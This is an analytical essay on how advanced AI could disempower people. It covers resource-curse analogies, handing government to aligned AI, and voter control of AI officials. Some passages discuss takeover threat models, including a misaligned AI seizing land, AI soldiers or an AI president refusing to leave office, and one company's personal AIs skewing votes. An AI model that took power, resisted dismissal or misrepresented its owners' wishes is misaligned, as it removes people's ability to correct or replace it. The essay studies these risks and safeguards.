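In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on income tax gains from building a school, because educated people earn more. If it lived on taxes from AI companies, the school would cost money without raising tax revenue.

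Rentier states are countries that live on income from a resource rather than taxes on their citizens. Many have grown slowly and remained poor, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Oil provides about 75 per cent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine would see a large shift towards revenue from AI companies as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. They expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and has a reason to prepare for the oil running out.

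Oil states differ more in how they treat their people than the comparison suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to provide public services to win support.

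*Position* (2026), a paper that recommends taxing AI use, overlooks this variation. It lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with such a low death rate. Its advice to pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to help citizens doesn't depend on the Oman example.

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each inhabitant, and Norwegians are among the richest and happiest people in the world. When Norway discovered oil, it already had a stable democracy, working courts and a civil service with little corruption. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before the money arrives.

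A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Economists also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, rejects the claim that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing, citing Norway, Australia, Chile and the United States. But a country could keep its factories while its government stopped listening to voters.

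Norway's government has also always needed its citizens. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of its revenue, and people still do the country's other work and staff its police. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can withstand a large oil income, but not that they could withstand the government losing every other reason to consult citizens. In Oman, the possibility of revolt protected people, but AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that possibility.

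### Whether everyone would lose power

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power in these ways, but he thinks that power would probably go to other people. If AI is aligned, the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, with help from far better AI.

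To test his view, he makes the best case he can for the opposite conclusion. In this scenario, about twenty companies in several rival blocs compete to sell AI. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. People who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. He finds the case more convincing than he expected, but he still worries more about misaligned AI and human power grabs. It may make little difference to someone with no capital and no seat in government whether power goes to machines or to a few hundred strangers.

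Knowing what is happening and having wealth may not be enough to keep power. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He also said that English kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. But the kings lost their power in open conflicts rather than gradually and by accident. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country. The aristocrats are a better precedent, because they stayed rich while others overtook them. But those others were also people, which fits Davidson's view.

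In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises such scenarios because people in them hardly resist. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that holds the process back, such as protest or political conflict. Expectations can also change what happens, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run that ruins a healthy bank. If enough people expect AI to take away their influence, the resulting conflict could change the course of events long before superintelligence arrives.

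This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but Kulveit and colleagues think growing corporate influence over politics and opinion would make it difficult for people to notice the decline and organise against it. Much may depend on timing, because a general strike can bring down a government while the country still runs on human work, but would achieve very little once machines have taken over the strikers' work.

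### Rights that outlast usefulness

Many people have rights without producing anything. A baby has a right to medical care, a retired bus driver keeps her vote, and someone who inherits shares receives dividends without ever working. When people stop being useful, they keep their rights unless someone makes the effort to take them away.

People who are still needed help protect the rights of those who aren't. Babies have parents who work and vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. These examples show that some people can keep their rights without being useful, but not that everyone could at once.

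Supporting people who no longer work might cost relatively little, however. In an economy fifty times as large as today's, 2 per cent of income would pay for everything people now consume, if prices stayed the same. Davidson thinks governments could easily impose a tax of more than 50 per cent on any income that AI systems earned. But people who live on such support are more vulnerable than workers, who can earn more if they lose their savings. A pensioner whose pension stops may have nothing to live on.

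*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and cannot realistically regain it. People often delegate decisions while remaining able to change the rules or take back the authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. For example, someone who can't follow how an AI runs the electricity grid may still have all the control she wants if her lights stay on, she can vote against the minister responsible, and a minister who loses has to leave office.

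### When the soldiers are machines

Today, a minister who refuses to leave office needs other people to help her stay. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused an order to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed whoever held the command codes would have carried out the order.

Engineers could instead build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Someone would have to define "unlawful", and anyone who could change the software could change the definition. If the machines served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, but if they served the state as an institution, even the president might end up signing whatever they gave her.

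Dividing control of the army's software would help. A legislature, a court and the government could each hold a key, so that none could use the software alone. This works as long as the keyholders understand what they are approving and don't conspire. They would probably need their own AI systems to check other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest giving citizens AI delegates that would represent their interests and could keep up with faster institutions. They also want governments to measure AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, and to track how many major business decisions AI makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

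These arrangements would be easier to agree on while armies still consist mostly of people. A general who doesn't yet know who will control the machines has a reason to want safeguards, and her soldiers can still refuse to help someone who tries to remove the safeguards.

### An AI with aims of its own

If the machines pursued aims of their own, dividing control of them among people would not protect anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, argue that being useful would not protect people from such an AI either, because for almost any aim it might have, happy and free people are not the most efficient means. If it wanted to build a power plant, people would slow it down. It would not need them for their variety of opinions, because it could design AI minds that differed far more than people do and used less energy. They think people who disagree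 tend to start from an outcome they like and then invent reasons why an AI would want it.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, replies that people are incredibly useful to an AI, so it would have no need to get rid of them. This is plausible as long as machines depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Once they don't, people would be in the position of the horses that lost their work to the motor car. The gains from trade that comparative advantage predicts would not stop a much stronger AI from taking people's land.

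People might still be able to bargain. A reply to *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in the standard models of war, fighting is rarely the normal outcome, even between unequal parties with different aims. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both can usually do better with a deal. Suppose an AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning everything, but would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of what is at stake by fighting. It can then expect a net 94 per cent from fighting, so it gains from any deal that leaves people less than 6 per cent. If its chance of winning rises to 99.99 per cent and its loss from fighting falls to 0.1 per cent, it will concede at most 0.11 per cent. The models therefore give more reason to expect peace than to expect good terms for people, and an AI that keeps growing stronger has a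 reason to reopen the deal.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a different reason to expect people to survive. It notes that people treat factory-farmed animals badly because the animals are useful to them. A superintelligence with no use for people would have no such motive to mistreat them, and even slight concern for their welfare might lead it to keep them alive and comfortable. Most people would probably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so were safe and took almost no resources, and an AI trained on human writing might feel the same about humanity. People could then live very well, but they would have a say over only a small share of the universe.

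A commenter answers with an argument from Yudkowsky. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would have to leave a gap for the light that reaches the Earth. That light is less than a billionth of the total, equivalent to about $45 out of a $100 billion fortune, yet billionaires don't give $45 to everyone who wants it. Others reply that people spend money on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. Another commenter thinks the outcome depends on a fragile balance, because people would die out if the AI cared slightly less, and it would give their opinions some weight if it cared slightly more.

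## Whether to hand control to machines that would govern better

Suppose that alignment succeeds and an AI would then govern a country better than any party on the ballot. Fewer patients would die in its hospitals, its budgets would balance, and it would never lie to the public. People would still have to decide whether to keep governing themselves.

A handover is a deliberate transfer of governing power to AI systems that people trust to serve human interests. Critics sometimes confuse it with successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity. *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, explores that view through Elon Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. In that view, humanity fulfils its purpose by producing superintelligence, even if nobody is left to see the result.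 Supporters of handover want machines in charge because they think people would live better that way, so a handover would have failed if the machines let humanity die out.

Support for handover seems fairly common among people who build AI, though most of the evidence is second-hand. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who describe a consensus among some Anthropic employees that people should in many cases hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He doesn't want this, but he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and he thinks it is much better than everyone dying.

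Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls handing governance to AI a terrible idea in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. But he favours letting machines do more tasks on their own in many cases, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, makes the same distinction between machines that govern people and machines that do more of people's work, but adds that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate.

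One reason is that many tasks contain political decisions. A machine that matches donated kidneys to patients is performing a task, but someone has to decide how much a patient's age should count. In a 2024 essay that Mills cites, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Even if the systems derived their standards from human values, as he suggested, they would be doing much of what governments do.

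### Government as a service

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who thinks AI is far from a normal technology, defended handing control to machines that would govern better. He treats the state as a provider of services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that cities would use robots to collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to exempt legislators or the president, who is supposed to be a public servant. He thinks the idea seems strange mainly to people with a nationalist view of the state, who want one of their own at the top.

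Alexander's five proposals range from machine soldiers loyal to democracy to a godlike AI that rules as it thinks best. The weakest is meant to stop anyone from seizing power with an army of machines. He doesn't think dividing the command is enough, because the officials who share it could conspire. A country could require most voters to approve every military order personally, but he doubts that any country would. He would rather build machine soldiers that believe in democracy and obey no one who tries to overthrow it.

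He accepts that this is already a form of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on what the machines believe. He compares this to the way countries now depend on the beliefs of human soldiers, but considers it more final. He calls the proposal Kemalist, after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Turkey's history suggests the objection that soldiers who defend democracy have to decide when it is in danger, and may decide wrongly. Its army regarded itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

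A stronger proposal would let an AI stand for president. Alexander imagines a ballot with four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned version of Claude. This Claude can't lie, has no selfish aims, consults others where it is weak, and agrees with the voter more than any of the politicians do. Alexander asks whether the voter would still choose a politician, and he thinks bad politicians already cause many deaths. He removes most of the worries voters would have by assuming the AI is perfect, but he finds it too cynical to insist that every such machine must have a hidden flaw.

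Another proposal gives every citizen a personal AI representative. Elected politicians may be corrupt or out of touch, and voters who decide everything directly don't have time to study the details. In Alexander's example, a ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act spends one cent on homelessness and $10 billion on the interest group behind it. A personal AI would learn its owner's politics from essays or a questionnaire, negotiate for thousands of hours with everyone else's AIs, and vote as she would if she were better informed, though she could override it on any issue.

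A personal AI that voted on its owner's behalf and misread their wishes would do little harm, but if one company supplied most of these AIs, they could all make the same mistake. Suppose 520,000 people in a city want a tram line and 480,000 don't. If the AIs misread one person in ten on each side, about 516,000 AIs vote for the tram and it still wins. If they misread one supporter in ten but none of the opponents, only 468,000 vote for the tram and it loses. The company could do this deliberately, and people who had stopped following local politics might never notice.

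Teslo thinks Alexander favours the strongest of his own proposals, which is to let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity if people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. People might tell it only to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, similarly wants people to give AI most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs should be able to think about moral questions and change their values as a result.

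Like Yudkowsky's proposal, this would avoid making today's moral mistakes permanent. But if a machine's values can change, tests done before the handover are weaker evidence of how it will govern fifty years later. People who disliked the new values would also have trouble telling whether the machine understood morality better than they did or had gone wrong.

### A plan to gain time

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how people could gain time before deciding whether to hand control to machines. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project recommends this course and considers it plausible enough to aim for, but does not predict it.

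Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace about 98.5 per cent of existing ones, mostly to data centres too large to hide. They then move the chips to sites that both can inspect. The plan assumes that each country secretly keeps the remaining 1.5 per cent and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a programme would take more than a decade to give either country a decisive advantage.

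The delay therefore has a limit. Treaties also break down, and Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and programs could eventually let small groups train dangerous AI on ordinary research equipment. People would have a decade or two to find out whether they could trust the machines, and might have to decide before they were sure.

During those years, people in the scenario work on alignment, spread AI's power widely and keep the changes reversible. One of the scenario's writers thinks that in practice people should mostly be handing decisions over to AI by the end, because the systems may be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The writer concedes that systems this good may be very difficult to build and may not emerge by default.

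Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. So by the time anyone decided on a handover, most people would already have lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

### Why people might rule anyway

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is one of the most prominent opponents of handover. He calls the belief that people will inevitably lose their leading role in the world a "silent consensus", because those who hold it rarely say so openly. He told Mills that the belief is extremely common in AI safety circles, although not everyone there thinks the loss would be good. He thinks the loss could happen through the competition that removes human managers from firms.

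Ball gives two arguments for human rule. The first is that people built civilisation, including its laws, music and morality, and those alive today look after what earlier generations left them. The second is that a citizen doesn't lose her vote because her neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why she should lose it to a more intelligent machine. He doesn't rely on the claim that machines lack real understanding, which he expects to fail as machines improve.

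The argument from inheritance is the weaker of the two. Hereditary kings also claimed the right to rule because of their ancestors, and Ball agrees that machines trained on almost everything people have written are in some sense heirs too. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a response to Ball's Harvard lecture of 22 October 2026, agrees that people should keep their leading role but objects that he gives no account of virtue or value to explain why human rule is worth defending. It also reads his proposals as restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, which would leave most people with little say. This summary is hostile, but any plan to keep humanity in charge has to specify which people would hold the power.

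The argument from standing is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's talents or ancestors. But people who have a right to decide can also delegate. Voters already leave interest rates to central banks and verdicts to judges, and they would be exercising their standing if they elected Alexander's AI president. The argument does rule out a machine that takes power without people's consent, or keeps it when they want it back.

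Some critics reply to Ball that people don't control the world now, since nobody directs humanity as a whole. Ball agrees that nobody does, but points out that no other species seriously competes with people for control of resources. He compares life after a handover to riding in a very comfortable car with no control over where it is going. But taxi passengers don't drive either, and they still get where they want to go. Ball's comparison is therefore a much stronger objection to a machine that chooses the goals, as in Alexander's strongest proposal, than to one that only carries out goals people have chosen.

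Teslo also worries about the outcome. She is struck that even in the futures many AI researchers consider good, people live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have consented.

Alexander can reply that a person may have more control over her own life under a good machine government than under a bad human one. Her vote barely affects the direction of a country of 300 million, while a competent health service might give her ten more years to live as she likes. This reply is strong for people who care mainly about their private lives, but weaker for those who want to persuade their neighbours, stand for office or change the law, because those efforts would have no effect under a permanent handover.

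### How anyone would know

An AI could be aligned without anyone being sure that it was. Alexander's strongest proposal applies only once people are satisfied that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts they could ever establish this.

According to Mills, supporters of handover point to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. The statistics can be convincing because cars make millions of similar trips and people can count the crashes. After n similar trips without a fatal crash, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of a fatal crash is below 3/n per trip, which is one in a million after three million trips.

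A national government produces far fewer results to count. If an AI had written 30 annual budgets without causing a disaster, the same rule would only show that the chance of a disaster was below about one in ten per budget. Thirty quiet years would also be weak evidence of how the AI would handle a war. People could run more tests in simulations, but these would help only if the AI behaved the same way when it held real power.

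Voters can't verify that human candidates are trustworthy either, and politicians have often deceived them. Countries therefore limit politicians' powers and time in office. Because people trust politicians without proof only within these limits, the comparison supports putting similar limits on an AI, not giving it power that nobody can take back. An AI might need stricter limits, because copies of one system in every ministry could share the same hidden fault, whereas human officials have different faults and sometimes catch one another's.

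Voters would also have to know whose aims the AI had. A system aligned with its makers can favour them at everyone else's expense. Whoever could retrain an AI president could change its opinions more thoroughly than any lobbyist can change a politician's. If machines had votes, whoever could run the most copies would win. Public research and many competing companies, as in *AI 2040*, would make it easier for outsiders to discover such tampering, but outsiders would be less able to prevent it if the government also controlled the soldiers.

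### Whether good government is enough

Amodei opposes government by AI with an old argument against autocracy, which he says applies "word for word." Supporters of autocracy, he writes, have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should refuse to trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency even if the claim is true.

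On this view, a government needs its citizens' authority as well as good results. Many colonies demanded independence without first proving that they would govern better than the empire did. Alexander might attribute these demands to the nationalist outlook he criticises. But a citizen who would happily vote for a foreign-born president can still object to a president from her own village whom nobody can vote out. The comparison with rubbish collection also leaves out the power to replace those in charge, since a city unhappy with its rubbish collectors can hire someone else.

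Refusing a handover can also do harm. If an AI-run health ministry would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, people who rejected it on principle would have to justify that choice to the families of those who died. Amodei accepts that automating particular tasks will save many lives, and in an earlier interview he said that society will really want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. He would let machines do the work while elected people remain responsible for it.

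*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a reply to Amodei's post, argues that if AI will change the world as much as he believes, a legitimate process would begin by asking the public whether to build it, and that the industry skipped this vote, the most important one. Amodei told CBS that some form of joint oversight by democratic governments would take years to set up, yet he has written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, and few people would have let a private inventor of the atom bomb decide what to do with it, even though no country held a referendum on electricity.

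The same essay concedes that if machines became good enough, leaving people in charge might feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. It objects mainly to a tiny group of technologists making the decision to hand over control, permanently and for everyone. It describes this as very different from individuals choosing to leave particular decisions to machines.

Some people think a machine could supply the missing consent by working out what everyone would agree to, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in a debate with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, that this leaves out humanity's actual consent. Shapira thinks the proposal already includes enough of it. Most people can be asked directly, like a patient who is awake. Doctors rely on a prediction of this kind when a patient is unconscious,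 but if she is awake, they have to ask her, even when they are certain she will say yes.

If 60 per cent of voters approved a permanent handover in a referendum, those voters would have given real consent. The other 40 per cent would be worse off than the losers of an ordinary election, because they could never try again, and people born later would never have a vote. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choice. A permanent handover might be far more pleasant than slavery, but voters would similarly be using a democratic vote to abolish later ones.

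### Machines that voters can dismiss

The objection from consent is much weaker if voters can dismiss the AI. Whether they would also be better governed depends on how likely the AI is to be faulty and how well voters can tell if it is.

Suppose that a year of human government is worth 100 points, a year under a trustworthy AI 120, and a year under a faulty one 40. Fifty years of human government would then be worth 5,000 points. Suppose also that voters who can dismiss the AI do so after five years if it is faulty, but also mistakenly dismiss one trustworthy AI in five at that point, and that human government returns in both cases. The table shows the expected value of 50 years under each arrangement.

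| Chance that the AI is faulty | Voters can't dismiss it | Voters can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,800 | 5,484 |
| 10% | 5,600 | 5,708 |
| 5% | 5,800 | 5,764 |
| 1% | 5,960 | 5,809 |

If there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI is faulty, a permanent handover is worse than human government, but a handover that voters can end is better. If the chance is below about 6 per cent, letting voters dismiss the AI makes the overall outcome worse, because they have few faulty systems to remove and sometimes remove a good one. Human review of a very accurate machine's work can make the results worse for the same reason.

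The result changes a lot if a faulty AI could cause a catastrophe. If each year under a faulty AI were worth −1,000 points, a permanent handover would be better only when the chance of a fault was below about 0.4 per cent, and a few decades of good budgets could not establish that the chance was that low. Citizens may also value self-government for its own sake. If being able to dismiss their government is worth even 4 points a year to them, the AI they can dismiss scores higher in every row. Amodei would presumably refuse to put a number on self-government.

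The table assumes that voters can recognise a faulty AI and that it leaves when they tell it to. If voters dismissed faulty and trustworthy systems equally often, the right to dismiss an AI would improve the total only when the chance of a fault was above 25 per cent, and above that level they would do better not to elect one. To tell them apart, voters would need sources of information that the AI didn't control, such as auditors with access to its records and rival systems from other developers.

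They would also need someone to enforce the election result. Alexander's weakest proposal could help, because AI soldiers loyal to democracy would remove an AI president that lost and refused to leave. This works only if the soldiers don't share the president's faults, so the country shouldn't build both from the same model or let the president update the soldiers' software.

Elections come too late to correct some decisions. An AI president with a four-year term could start a nuclear war in its first week, and dismissing it afterwards wouldn't undo the damage. Voters or their representatives could therefore require their approval before a few kinds of decision, such as going to war or changing the constitution, and leave the rest to the machine. A personal AI representative offers finer control, since its owner can overrule it on a single vote, but only if the owner knows the vote is taking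 place.

Dismissing the machine becomes harder the longer it has governed well. After 40 years, there might be no living official who had written a budget or run a hospital system, and going back to human government could do more harm than keeping a moderately faulty AI. People would still have the legal right to take power back, but they would be afraid to use it. Competition could add to that fear if other countries had prospered while letting their machines govern with few limits.

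A country could guard against this by making the AI's authority expire every few years unless voters renewed it. Power would then return to people by default, whereas if voters only had the right to dismiss the AI, a busy or contented public would leave it in power by doing nothing. The country would have to keep training officials who could take over, and occasionally let them do some of the governing, even though the AI would do it better.

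## When a scenario can be left out of a plan

Anyone who trains officials, doctors or engineers today is counting on human skill still being useful when the training ends. Some people think planners can ignore the possibility that it won't be, because every plan would do equally well if AI fully replaced human workers.

Suppose a hospital has a fixed training budget and two ways to spend it. Plan A pays for short courses in working with diagnostic machines and brings benefits quickly. Plan B trains specialists over many years. If machines soon become so good that nobody on the staff improves any result, the hospital will have wasted the same amount under either plan. It can therefore choose between them by considering only the other scenarios.

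### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the logic, which he called the sure-thing principle, in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the decision. He then realizes that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result.

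His formal version fits the hospital more closely. If two plans have the same outcome in some scenario, the choice between them depends only on the scenarios where their outcomes differ. How good or bad the shared outcome is doesn't affect the choice. Full replacement might bring everyone comfort or ruin, but if it did so under both plans, it would give the hospital no more reason to prefer A or B.

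For a planner who compares plans by expected value, the principle is a matter of arithmetic. The difference between the plans is

D = Σ p(s) × [A(s) − B(s)]

where p(s) is the probability of scenario s, A(s) and B(s) measure how well each plan turns out in it, and Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. Plan A is better if D is positive. With invented numbers, the hospital's sum might look like this.

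| Scenario | Probability | A's outcome minus B's | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Human skill counts for ten more years | 0.3 | +10 | +3 |
| Slow progress | 0.2 | −20 | −4 |
| Total | 1 | | −1 |

Plan B is better by 1. If the probability of full replacement rises to 0.9 and the other two scenarios keep their proportions, their probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.04. The sum is then 0.6 − 0.8, so B is still better, by 0.2. A higher probability of full replacement makes the choice less important but never reverses it. A doctor who thinks full replacement is nearly certain and an administrator who thinks it is a fantasy should vote for the same plan, provided they agree about the rest. This argument works at any probability below 1, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence being too remote to plan for.

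Not everyone accepts Savage's principle. The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. He then offered an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people prefer the chance of $5 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each, so according to Savage, anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Savage himself chose inconsistently at first, and later decided that he had made a mistake.

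People who defend the inconsistent choice usually say that certainty has value in itself. Even if it does, neither plan offers the hospital certainty, so the objection has little force here.

### News that changes the other odds

A more practical difficulty is that the ratio between the other two probabilities seldom stays the same. Suppose the hospital's managers read that AI is improving faster than they thought. They will raise the probability of full replacement, but they should also lower the probability of slow progress relative to that of ten more years of useful human skill. If the three probabilities become 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the sum is 0.8 − 0.4, and plan A wins by 0.4.

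With these outcomes, A is better if ten more years of useful skill is more than twice as likely as slow progress. The managers can leave the probability of full replacement out of their comparison, but they can't ignore the evidence that made them raise that probability.

### When earlier choices outlast the people who made them

The argument also assumes that full replacement turns out the same whatever people did beforehand. By definition, people can't improve what machines achieve once full replacement has begun, but what they did earlier may still have effects, just as a woman's will determines who inherits her estate after she has died and can no longer add to it.

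Suppose the staff who take the short courses learn enough about diagnostic machines to insist on a rule that the machines get a patient's consent. Patients would benefit from the rule long after the staff had stopped being useful. If the rule makes full replacement better by 3 under plan A, it adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the sum, and plan A comes out 0.5 ahead instead of 1 behind.

The choice now depends on the probability of full replacement. The hospital should choose A if that probability is 0.5, but B if it is 0.3, because the consent rule then adds only 0.9 to A's side and the other scenarios favour B by 1.4. The two plans are equal at 0.4.

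Most of a hospital's training decisions will have little effect on life under full replacement. Other decisions could affect it a great deal, such as who controls an army's software, whether an AI government's authority expires, and how to give the machines the aims their makers intend. A constitutional lawyer has reason to include full replacement in her plans because her work might matter most in that scenario.

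Ignoring the years before full replacement can cause a similar mistake. If replacement began in 2034, staff from the short courses might have done five years of useful work by then, while many of plan B's trainees would still be in training. The hospital can enter a zero for full replacement only if replacement arrives before either plan has produced anything, or if the plans have done equally well by then.

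### When plans change the odds

A student would be wrong to skip revising for an exam because she thinks she will either pass or fail, and revising is a waste of time in either case. She is assuming that revising doesn't change her probability of passing.

The formula for D contains the same assumption, because it uses one set of probabilities for both plans. If the plan affects them, the difference becomes

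D = Σ [p_A(s) × A(s) − p_B(s) × B(s)]

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities under each plan. A planner who uses this version needs to know how good each scenario is, and not just how much the plans differ in it.

Suppose a government is choosing between two technology policies. Full replacement is worth 0 under either, because the machines would be out of control, while the other scenarios are worth 40 on average under policy A and 42 under policy B. If the probability of full replacement is 0.5 under both, B is better, by 21 to 20. But if policy A includes a treaty that reduces this probability to 0.45, A is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22 and is better by 1.

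If full replacement would instead be wonderful and worth 100, the treaty does harm by making it less likely. Policy A is then worth 45 + 22 = 67 and policy B is worth 50 + 21 = 71, so B is better. The government's choice therefore depends on whether full replacement would be good or bad, although the hospital's did not.

Few hospitals can change how likely superintelligence is, but governments and AI companies can, and forecasters have begun to say so. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking for himself. He thinks developing AI in the fastest and easiest way would carry about a 50% chance of an AI takeover. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect people to develop it that way. Anyone who helps set the pace of AI development can't treat the chance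 of a takeover as fixed when planning, since it partly depends on what they decide.

A private citizen has far less influence, but even a tiny change in the odds may matter a lot when the stakes are enormous. This is one reason some planners give extra weight to the scenarios they can affect.

### When one option costs more

Plans A and B cost the same, but the hospital might also ask whether to spend anything on training at all. Suppose training costs 10 now and brings a gain of 30, but only if human skill still matters later.

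If the probability that it counts is 0.5, the expected gain is 15 and the hospital comes out ahead by 5. If the probability is 0.3, the expected gain is 9 and the hospital loses 1. Training is worth the money only if the probability is above one third.

Full replacement stays in this calculation because its outcome now differs between the two options. A hospital that trained nobody would still have its 10. The same scenario can therefore be irrelevant to which training plan the hospital should choose but still determine whether it should train anyone.

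The answer also depends on how much the saved money would be worth under full replacement. If machines made everything so plentiful that another 10 bought nothing anyone lacked, the hospital would lose nothing by spending it on the training. At a probability of 0.3, the training would then be worth 0.3 × 20 = 6, and it would be worth doing at any probability above zero. If money instead became twice as valuable, because patients had lost their wages and needed help with their bills, the hospital would break even only at a probability of 0.5.

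### How far the forecasts differ

The hospital therefore needs at least a rough idea of how likely full replacement is and how soon it might come, but people who have studied the question disagree by decades on how soon.

Several of the shortest forecasts date from November 2026. Christiano gave figures in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). The same month, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expect AI to take over AI research within about a year. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a slower view against Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026).

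Other forecasts are older. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave his in another interview with Patel. Scott Alexander listed his in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

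| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, to Patel | AI much better than people at almost everything, which people could hardly compete with or control | About 1 in 3 within a year, if development does not slow |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially |
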